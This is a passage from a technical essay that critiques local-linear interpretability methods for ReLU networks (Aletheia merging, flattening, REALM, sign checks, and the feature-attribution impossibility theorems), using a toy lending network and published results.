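The smoking example shows that the last reading isn't always reliable. The plot can also leave out most of the data, because Sudjianto and colleagues exclude single-class regions, which are small and so have formulas that are hard to check. In the FICO network, this removes 98.2% of the regions. Each removed region holds at least one borrower, so the remaining lines describe at most 8% of the training borrowers.

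Mixed signs have two possible causes, and the lending network has both. For applicants with an income of 0, the income coefficient is −1 if debt is 2 and +2 if debt is −1. The effect of income depends on debt, which is an interaction. For applicants with a debt of 2, the coefficient changes from −1 to +1 when income rises above 2, which is a nonlinear effect of income itself. Distinguishing the two causes requires knowing where the regions lie, which the coefficients alone don't show.

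PiML therefore offers a pairwise plot with one point per region. It plots a feature's coefficient against the region's average value of either that feature, to reveal nonlinear effects, or another feature, to reveal interactions. The plot works less well when the features are correlated. For the lender in whose records debt is always the negative of income, the two versions of the plot are mirror images, so a reader could not tell a nonlinear effect of income from an interaction with debt.

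*Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023) applies these plots outside finance, to an engineering network that predicts remaining useful life. It warns that they show only local behaviour and may not reflect the model as a whole.

### Aletheia's merging algorithm

Plots with hundreds of lines are hard to read, so Sudjianto and colleagues also reduce the number of local functions. Their algorithm works as follows:

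1. Compute the average row of each occupied region, and link each region to its T nearest neighbours by these averages. T starts at about 1% of the number of regions and grows until the links connect all of them.
2. Start with every function in its own cluster. Repeatedly merge the two linked clusters whose coefficients and intercepts are most similar, until K clusters remain. A search over values from 1 to 20 sets K.
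3. Absorb every cluster with too few rows, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large one.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the rows and outcomes in each cluster, with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many features.

In the lending example, linking each region to its two nearest neighbours connects exactly the wedges that share a boundary. The functions (1, −3, 1.5) and (2, −2, 0.5) are 1.73 apart, as are (−1, −1, 1.5) and (0, 0, 0.5). The other linked pairs are 2.83 apart. With K = 2, the algorithm therefore combines the two wedges where h1 is on, with 85 applicants, and the two where it is off, with 15. The second cluster is below the threshold of 30, so the algorithm merges it into the first, and a single logistic regression replaces all four formulas. This regression can have only one income coefficient, and if that coefficient is positive, it no longer shows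 the negative effect of income for the ten applicants with high debts.

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on each of four data sets. ChirpWave is a simulated wave whose frequency changes along its single feature. The table gives average test results, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower MSE and higher AUC are better.

| Data set | Original network | Merged functions | Average number of clusters |
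|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave (MSE) | 0.0486 (0.0356) | 0.0721 (0.0540) | 10.3 |
| CoCircles (AUC) | 0.917 (0.016) | 0.872 (0.029) | 9.4 |
| BostonHouse (MSE) | 0.0074 (0.0027) | 0.0079 (0.0021) | 4.0 |
| FicoHeloc (AUC) | 0.800 (0.009) | 0.805 (0.009) | 1.6 |

The FICO result is the most useful for a lender. The network usually reduces to one or two linear models, which predict slightly better than the network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is overcomplicated for these data and that logistic regression is enough. They describe performance on the other data sets as close to the original, but that is true only for the house price data. The error on ChirpWave rose by 48%, and the AUC on CoCircles fell by 0.045.

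The merged model's coefficients explain its predictions exactly, but not the original network's. That is enough for a lender that replaces the network with the merged model. If the lender keeps using the network, the merged functions only approximate it, as LIME's do. Comparing the two models' logits on test rows would show how good the approximation is. A similar AUC doesn't show this, because step 4 fits the functions to the outcomes rather than to the network's logits, and two models with the same AUC can still give many applicants different scores.

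Merging can also lose the convexity of linear regions, so an applicant halfway between two members of a cluster may belong to another cluster. The network's logit is continuous, but step 4 fits each cluster's function separately, so the functions on either side of a cluster boundary generally disagree there. Two nearly identical applicants can therefore get noticeably different scores.

Sudjianto and colleagues also compute p-values and confidence intervals for the merged coefficients. In one CoCircles cluster, the coefficient of the first feature is 4.36, with a 95% interval from 2.80 to 5.92. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the standard formulas assume that the clusters were chosen in advance, while in this case the same training rows determined the network, the clusters and the coefficients.

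### Flattening and pruning

Finding an applicant's region in a merged model still requires the original network. To avoid this, Sudjianto and colleagues "flatten" the merged functions into a new network with one hidden layer. Each function becomes one hidden unit, with its coefficients as weights and its intercept as bias. A regression then sets the output weights, and further training adjusts the whole network.

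Flattening gave an AUC of 0.885 on CoCircles, slightly better than merging, and 0.796 on FicoHeloc, slightly worse. Networks of the same size with random starting weights did worse, at 0.828 and 0.755. But their results varied about ten times as much between repetitions on FicoHeloc, so part of the gap may be explained by a minority of training runs that failed.

*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) describes the original version of flattening, which skips the merging. Every local function that isn't constant becomes a hidden unit, and only the output weights need fitting. For the lending network, the new units are ReLU(x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5), ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5) and ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 1.5). These units switch where the local functions equal zero, not where h1 and h2 switched, so no output weights can reproduce the lending network exactly.

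Knauth tested the accuracy of flattened networks by training 25 networks of each size to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. With two hidden layers of 30 units, flattening raised average accuracy from 96.9% to 97.3%. With a single layer of two units, it lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.8%, perhaps because such a small network has too few local functions.

Pruning then shrinks the flattened network by repeatedly removing the unit with the smallest output weight and refitting the output layer. Knauth applied this to a home-lending data set with 55 features and equal numbers of defaulting and non-defaulting loans.

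| Network | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, three layers of 10 units | 75.3% | 0.847 |
| Flattened, 201 units | 76.6% | 0.846 |
| Pruned to 17 units | 76.8% | 0.846 |
| Pruned to 3 units | 76.0% | 0.843 |
| Pruned to 2 units | 75.9% | 0.843 |

Two units do nearly as well as 201, which suggests that most of the original network's regions were unnecessary for these data. The 17-unit network has the highest test accuracy of those compared, so its figure is slightly optimistic. The pruning rule is questionable because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 makes the unit more likely to be removed, even though the network's function stays the same. The output weight multiplied by the length of the incoming weight vector would be a better criterion.

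The two-unit network also shows how to investigate a mixed sign. In its smaller region, a higher credit score raises the predicted risk of default. Knauth found that this region contains only borrowers with high credit scores, small loans relative to the value of their homes, and no late payments. The intercept there is strongly negative, so the network predicts repayment for all of them. The odd sign therefore does not harm the classifications, but a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would still charge these borrowers slightly more for a better credit score.

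### Clustering activation patterns instead of coefficients

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) also replaces many regions with a few linear models. The paper points out that Re3 doesn't combine regions into larger groups. REALM first trains a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network. It then clusters the student's activation patterns into a few groups, called regimes, and fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to each regime. The prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, with most of the weight on the regimes whose typical pattern is closest to the applicant's.

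A separate logistic regression, the explanatory gate, predicts an applicant's regime from the features. A lender can use it to see roughly why an applicant got one formula and not another, which Aletheia's list of merged regions doesn't show. In the basic version of REALM, the gate only approximates the real assignment. A variant uses the gate to assign applicants, and Cheng and colleagues report that this variant performs about as well as the basic version.

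Similar patterns don't guarantee similar formulas. In the lending network, switching h1 changes the coefficients by (2, −2), twice as much as switching h2 does, but a distance between patterns gives both units the same weight. Cheng and colleagues cite the linear models' good predictions as evidence that the student is nearly linear within each regime. But they fit those models to the true outcomes, so good predictions don't show that the models match the student, let alone the original network. They report accuracy competitive with similar methods. They also analyse an idealised case, in which adding regimes can improve the fit to the data but makes small changes to an input more likely to change its regime.

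A lender can avoid these approximations by training a network that has few regions. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that a sparsity constraint on the weights left little more than ten non-constant functions on CoCircles. Aletheia had found 530 functions in an unconstrained network. PiML's recommended approach is to start with a fairly large network and increase a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to reduce the number of functions. The remaining functions still describe the lender's network exactly.

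## Checking whether a tabular model relies on sensible features

Even a network with few regions and exact formulas may use its input columns in ways that a loan officer or a doctor would reject. Sudjianto and colleagues explain that a regulated lender has to evaluate whether a model is conceptually sound, which includes checking that each variable's effect agrees with business knowledge. For example, a lower credit score should mean a higher risk of default.

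### Writing down the expected signs first

Before looking at the coefficients, the lender should list, for each column, whether a higher value ought to raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged when the other columns stay the same. The list has to come first because it is easy to think of a reason for either sign after seeing it. It also has to account for how the columns and the outcome are coded. In the home-lending data that Sudjianto and colleagues used, the delinquency column is 1 for borrowers who are up to date and the outcome is 1 for default, so the expected sign is negative.

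For the lending network, income should raise the repayment score and debt should lower it. We then compare these expectations with the coefficients in each occupied region. Among the 100 applicants in the previous section, the only reversed sign is that of the income coefficient in the high-debt wedge. Only h2 is on there, and a higher income lowers the scores of ten applicants.

The lender then inspects the region that disagrees. Its formula is 0.5 − (x1 + x2 − 1), so income affects the score only through h2, which penalises income and debt equally. In the high-income wedge, h1 more than offsets the penalty on income, but in the high-debt wedge h1 is off. The ten applicants can't show whether that penalty is justified, because they all have income 0 and debt 2. If h2 were ReLU(x2 − 1), without income, each of them would still get a logit of −0.5.

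We can see how much the odd sign matters by raising the income of one of these applicants while keeping debt at 2, as in the table.

| Income | Logit | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The applicant's income would have to rise by more than four standard deviations before the score improved. This is a serious fault unless the outcomes support it, so the lender should check how often other applicants with high debts and varied incomes defaulted, preferably using rows that weren't in the training data. The network was right if those with higher incomes defaulted more often.

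If the outcomes don't support a negative income coefficient, the last step is to train a second network that can't have one. With one hidden layer, a region's income coefficient is the sum, over the units that are on, of each unit's income weight times its output weight. These products are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. If training keeps every product at or above zero, no region can have a negative income coefficient. Retraining is safer than editing one weight by hand, because removing income from h2 would also raise the logit for the 60 applicants at (2, 0.5) from 2.0 to 3.5. The lender can compare the two networks on held-out applicants, and if the constrained one predicts about as well, there is little reason to keep the original.

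In a larger network, the lender also needs a rule for which disagreements to pursue. With 62 regions and 55 columns, there are 3,410 coefficients, and some will have an unexpected sign but hardly affect anyone. The rule could set a minimum coefficient size and a minimum number of applicants. The lender should set this rule, too, before seeing the results.

### A home-lending network with 62 regions

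Sudjianto and colleagues applied their method to a home-lending data set, which they had modified for confidentiality. It has 55 predictors and a million rows, about 1% of which are defaults. They used a third of the rows for training and a third for testing, and sampled the non-defaults so that both classes were equally common. This sampling shouldn't affect the expected signs, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. A logit of 0 in the balanced data corresponds to a default risk of about 1% in the original data.

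The network had two hidden layers of five units, and the training loans occupied 62 regions, 14 of which contained only one loan or only one class. The two most important variables were the current credit score and the forecast loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Sudjianto and colleagues report that a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default and a higher loan-to-value ratio raised it, as expected. They don't say how many of the 62 regions showed each effect.

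Their merging algorithm reduced the 62 regions to three by grouping similar neighbouring regions and fitting a new model to each group. The counts of the rarer outcome below are calculated from the published default rates.

| Merged region | Loans | Share in default | Loans with the rarer outcome | Local AUC | Global AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | about 2,580 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
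| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | 72 | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | 32 | 0.987 | 0.736 |

Credit score and loan-to-value ratio mattered most in the largest region. Among borrowers with low credit quality, the most important variable was whether they were already behind on payments. Among those with high credit quality, an important variable was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. Sudjianto and colleagues explain that lenders applied stricter standards after the crisis.

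These explanations are plausible, but analysts should state their expectations before seeing the results. The prediction horizon, the length of time over which the model predicts default, shows why. A longer horizon lowered the predicted risk in the low-quality region and raised it in the high-quality one. Sudjianto and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with business intuition and credit theory. They may well be right, but this expectation appears only alongside the result, so the result couldn't have contradicted it.

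The merged model had a test AUC of 0.8388, compared with 0.8316 for the original network. A flattened version with three hidden units reached 0.8368. The improvement is small and comes from a single split of the data. If the test set was about as large as the training set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.005, although comparing two models on the same loans is more precise than that suggests. The paper also reports a test AUC of 0.8429 for the original network. If that figure is correct, merging made the predictions slightly worse.

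The merged regions may not be necessary. The formula for the largest region has an AUC of 0.854 on all the training loans, as high as the 0.8532 of the three formulas together. A lender who only needs to rank borrowers could therefore try one logistic regression, which has one sign per variable and is much easier to check. The AUC of 0.987 in the smallest region is weak evidence for separate formulas, because the region has only 32 defaults for 55 coefficients and an intercept, and the AUC was measured on the loans used to fit the formula. The penalty on large coefficients reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it.

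In Knauth's two-unit network, the odd signs were in the formula for a small region of very safe borrowers. Pruning the network to one unit made that formula constant, which removed the odd signs but made the model less accurate. In other tests, most regions with strange formulas had a single row or a single class, and the network classified their rows accurately. Knauth still asks whether such formulas could cause robustness problems. Accuracy on existing rows doesn't rule this out, because a new borrower may fall into the same region with a combination of values that no earlier borrower had.

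### Petals, sepals and domain expertise

Barua and colleagues claim in their abstract that Re3 can align feature importance with domain expertise. Their main evidence is the iris data, where petal measurements are well known to separate the species better than sepal measurements. Averaged over all test flowers, petal measurements rank above sepal measurements in importance at every network depth, and with three hidden layers the importance of the sepal measurements falls to nearly zero.

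However, the regional profiles showed that several versicolor regions rely mainly on sepal width and one on sepal length, while some setosa regions use all four measurements about equally. Barua and colleagues conclude that the network behaves like a group of specialised classifiers. But they profile regions by contributions, which depend on the flowers' measurements as well as the coefficients. The table gives each species' average for each measurement, in standard deviations from the overall mean, calculated from the 150 flowers in the data set.

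| Species | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Versicolor | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Virginica | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 |

Versicolor petals are close to the average size, so multiplying a coefficient by the standardised value gives a small contribution even if the coefficient is large. If all four coefficients were equally large, sepal width would still dominate for a typical versicolor, and all four features would matter for a typical setosa. This could explain much of the pattern without any specialised classifiers, although it doesn't explain the region that emphasises sepal length. Comparing the coefficients directly, or using an average virginica as the baseline, would show whether the network relies on sepals there.

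The same caution applies to misclassified flowers. Barua and colleagues say that the network used sepal features instead of petal features when it wrongly labelled a flower in the largest region as virginica. All flowers in a region share the same coefficients, so for a given class the difference in contributions must come from the flower's measurements or, for contributions to a probability, from how certain the prediction was.

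On the diabetes, phone-sensor and spam data, the main article doesn't test the claim about domain expertise. It reports that Re3's rankings resemble those of LIME and SHAP, but all three methods explain the same network, so if the network relied on an irrelevant column, good explanations would all rank that column as important. The comparison of the top and bottom features doesn't involve expert knowledge either.

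A real test on the diabetes survey would be easy to set up. Before training, a doctor could predict that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a high body-mass index raise the score for diabetes, and that physical activity lowers it. The analyst would then count the respondents for whom each prediction holds. The doctor would have to allow for the absence of age from the 16 columns in the experiment, because columns that tend to change with age, such as blood pressure and difficulty walking, may partly stand in for it.

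The coefficients for the phone sensors may have no expected sign. The task is to distinguish standing from walking using readings along six axes. Walking moves a phone back and forth, so a strong reading in either direction could indicate walking, and the coefficient for an axis could reasonably be positive in some regions and negative in others. Any expectation has to be about the size of the reading instead. For spam, an expert could predict the signs for a list of words in advance, but Barua and colleagues report no such list.

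### Duplicate columns and small regions

When two columns contain the same information, a coefficient can have the wrong sign even though every prediction is reasonable. If a lender's file contains income twice, as x1 and x2, then 3·x1 − 2·x2 gives every applicant the same score as x1 alone. A check of the signs would flag x2, although the score rises with income, as it should.

| Model | Sum of the two coefficients | Score if both columns are 2 | Score if x1 is 2 and x2 is wrongly entered as 0 |
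|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The lender can avoid the false alarm by adding the coefficients of duplicate columns and checking the sign of the sum. The difference between the models still matters, because they respond very differently to an error in the file, as the last column of the table shows. A penalty on squared weights favours the second model, since 0.5² + 0.5² is the smallest sum of squares for two coefficients that add to 1. Sudjianto and colleagues similarly recommend penalised regressions for data with many columns, where strong correlations can make coefficients unstable and hard to interpret.

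Near-duplicate columns are more common than exact copies. If two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.99, the scores from x1 and from 3·x1 − 2·x2 differ by a standard deviation of only 0.28, so most applicants would get similar scores from either model. The home-lending data include the borrower's credit score both at the time of prediction and when the loan began. A positive coefficient for the original score could make sense, even though a lender might expect both scores to lower the risk of default, because among borrowers with the same current score, those who started with a higher score have seen it fall further. The expected sign of a column's coefficient therefore depends on which other columns are in the model.

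Two common tests give different results for duplicate columns. If the lender deletes x2 and retrains, the predictions are just as good because x1 contains the same information, so the column isn't needed, even if the original network relied on it heavily. If the lender instead shuffles x2 among the applicants without retraining, the scores from 3·x1 − 2·x2 change a great deal, which shows that this network uses the column. But shuffling also creates applicants whose two incomes disagree, and the training data contained no such applicants.

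Small regions cause a related problem, because they hold too few loans to check the network's coefficients one by one. In the home-lending network, the 16 largest regions hold 5,981 loans. If the total is the same as in the merged table, the other 46 regions average about 13 loans each, and each region has 55 coefficients and an intercept. With 13 loans, infinitely many sets of coefficients give each loan the same logit as the network does, and their signs can differ widely.

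Even a region with many rows may contain little evidence. One of the 16 largest regions has 206 loans, of which only about 8 defaulted. A lender checking the sign of the credit score coefficient there would do better to pool the region with its neighbours and test only that sign than to judge 55 coefficients separately.

### Sensible signs, causes and fairness

A coefficient with the expected sign describes how the network's output changes when someone edits a column. Changing the same thing about a real person may not affect their outcome in the same way. For example, the diabetes survey records whether respondents have had their cholesterol checked. People with diagnosed diabetes probably see doctors more often, so a doctor would find a positive coefficient reasonable, but checking someone's cholesterol doesn't give them diabetes. Finding out whether a feature causes the outcome requires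 an experiment, or causal assumptions that can't come from the network's weights.

A model whose coefficients have sensible signs can still be unfair. Suppose a lender removes the column for ethnic group, and average income differs between two groups by one standard deviation. In the low-debt wedge of the lending network, the average logits of the two groups then differ by 2, even if their debts are identical. The coefficients for income and debt look reasonable, and there is no coefficient for group. To find the disparity, the lender has to compare approvals and errors between the groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

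### Planting a feature on purpose

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features a network ought to use, so it is hard to tell whether a check works. One solution is to plant a feature whose role is known, most simply by writing it into the weights. For example, we can add a column x3 to the lending network for the time of day an application arrived, and add the term 3·ReLU(x3 − 2) to the logit. We then know that late applications get a higher score.

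For every applicant with x3 below 2, the coefficient of x3 is 0. If the file contains no later applications, all occupied regions pass the check, even though the network has a rule that no lender would want. Regional coefficients describe the network only near the rows supplied. To find the planted rule, the lender has to include unusual but possible values of each column.

A planted feature can also be part of the training data. For example, the analyst adds one column that matches the outcome for 95% of the training rows but is random in the test rows, and a second column that is random in both. The network may not learn to use the first column, so after training the analyst shuffles that column in the training rows to find out. If the network does use it, a good check should flag the first column and ignore the second. Adding a near-copy of income would also test how the check handles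 correlated features. Strong planted signals are easier to find than subtle ones, so the test should include signals of several strengths.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026) ran tests on known functions of two features, including checkerboards and concentric rings. The output of the rings function depends only on the distance from the centre, so they measured how the difference between the two features' contributions varied around a circle. They found extra variation with SHAP that was related to the directions of the axes, and it shrank when they revealed each feature's value in many small steps instead of one. They rightly describe these tests as diagnostics rather than benchmarks, because a known function determines the outputs and slopes but not the correct way to divide an output between two features.

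A known-answer test needs a question with a definite answer, such as whether the output rises when a given feature increases by a given amount.

### When attributions can't answer local questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study this kind of question. A user sees a feature's attribution for one input and wants to know how the output would change if that feature moved by up to δ in either direction. For example, the user might ask whether raising the feature would help an applicant, which the paper calls recourse, or whether the output responds to the feature at all.

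Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

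Three functions of income show the problem. The baseline is an income of 0 and the applicant has an income of 2.

| Function of income x | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution of income | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | +2 | −1 |
| −ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The first two functions have the same attribution, but a small raise increases the score in one and lowers it in the other. The first and third respond identically to a small raise but have different attributions. Adding a separate term for debt would not change this, because the methods are linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. They do this by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing it further away, where the baseline has some weight.

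The main theorem puts this in terms of a test. Suppose that the user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of a correct decision in the worst case when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline have some weight outside the range of changes the user asks about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include functions that bend outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

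The lending network shows the same failure. An applicant at (1, 1.2) is in the high-debt wedge and has a logit of −0.7. With (0, −1) as the baseline, income has an integrated gradients attribution of +1.29 and a Shapley value of +0.5, but its local coefficient is −1. A small raise would therefore lower the score, even though both attributions are positive. Zero attributions can mislead in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect.

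The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models a·x^n − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and state that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of them. This result holds if the baseline values average 0, as in standardised data, but the printed proposition omits this condition. For n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

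### Experiments with small tabular networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on five tabular data sets: wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein locations in bacteria, and the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. For each data set, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained the predictions for 20 test rows. The networks had average test accuracies of 80% to 100% on the first four data sets and a mean squared error of 4.5 on the abalone data.

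They found the right answers by running the network on altered rows. For every numerical feature, they made 20 copies of the row and changed the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they compared the average output of the copies with higher values to that of the copies with lower values. For the second question, a feature counted as influential if the output varied more than it did in 80% of a comparison sample. They then used 40 different cut-offs to test whether the attribution could predict these answers.

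SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better, but they failed in many cases. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for the gradient to describe their behaviour in a wider neighbourhood of the input.

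Part of the poor result for SHAP and integrated gradients has a simpler cause than the theorem. The recourse test took an attribution above the cut-off to mean that increasing the feature would help. Suppose the model's output is just x1, the applicant's income, scaled so that the average is 0. If an applicant's income is −1, its attribution relative to the average is −1, yet a raise would help. Even for a linear model, the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the slope only if the feature is above its baseline value. With the mean as the baseline, this is true for about half the rows if the values are spread evenly around it.

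This also helps to explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline (the mean in standardised data) than with each feature's minimum. No feature can be below its minimum, so in a linear model the attribution's sign always matches the slope's. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline would have been a fairer test. The experiments do reflect how people use these methods, since Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions to decide which features to adjust. A lender shouldn't use attributions this way to advise applicants.

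### Local questions that remain answerable

The theorems don't rule out using the gradient for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a proposition to this effect, but as printed it uses one δ for a whole class of models, which doesn't work for ReLU networks in general. For any δ, some network is flat for the first half of that distance and steep after it, so it has the same gradient as a network that is flat throughout. The statement is true for a single network and input, and the distance to the region's boundary shows how small the change has to be. The applicant at (1, 1.2) can raise income by 0.2 before h1 switches on, and up to that point each extra 0.1 lowers the logit by exactly 0.1.

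Comparisons within a region also remain informative. If the baseline is inside the range that the question covers, the theorem's first condition fails. If the baseline is also in the input's region, dividing a feature's integrated-gradients attribution by the difference between its input and baseline values gives the model's slope for that feature. The user has to know that the baseline and the input share a region, and can check this from their activation patterns but not from the attribution alone.

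For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and that an effect of at least ε matters. By their formula, n random changes of up to δ detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

and there are no false alarms if the feature has no effect. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In their example with ten features, a 5% change in the inputs and a 1% change in the output, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

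When only one feature varies, we can check a ReLU network exactly, without random changes, by cutting the line at every boundary, as for integrated gradients. The output is linear between cuts, so its highest and lowest values are at the cuts or at the ends of the range. For the applicant at (1, 1.2), the only cut as income rises from 1 to 2 is at 1.2. The logit falls from −0.7 to −0.9 at the cut and then rises to −0.1, so a raise of less than 0.4 lowers the logit and a larger one increases it. The same calculation works if several features change in fixed proportions, such as debt falling by half of each increase in income. Only a search over all combinations of changes requires exponential computation.
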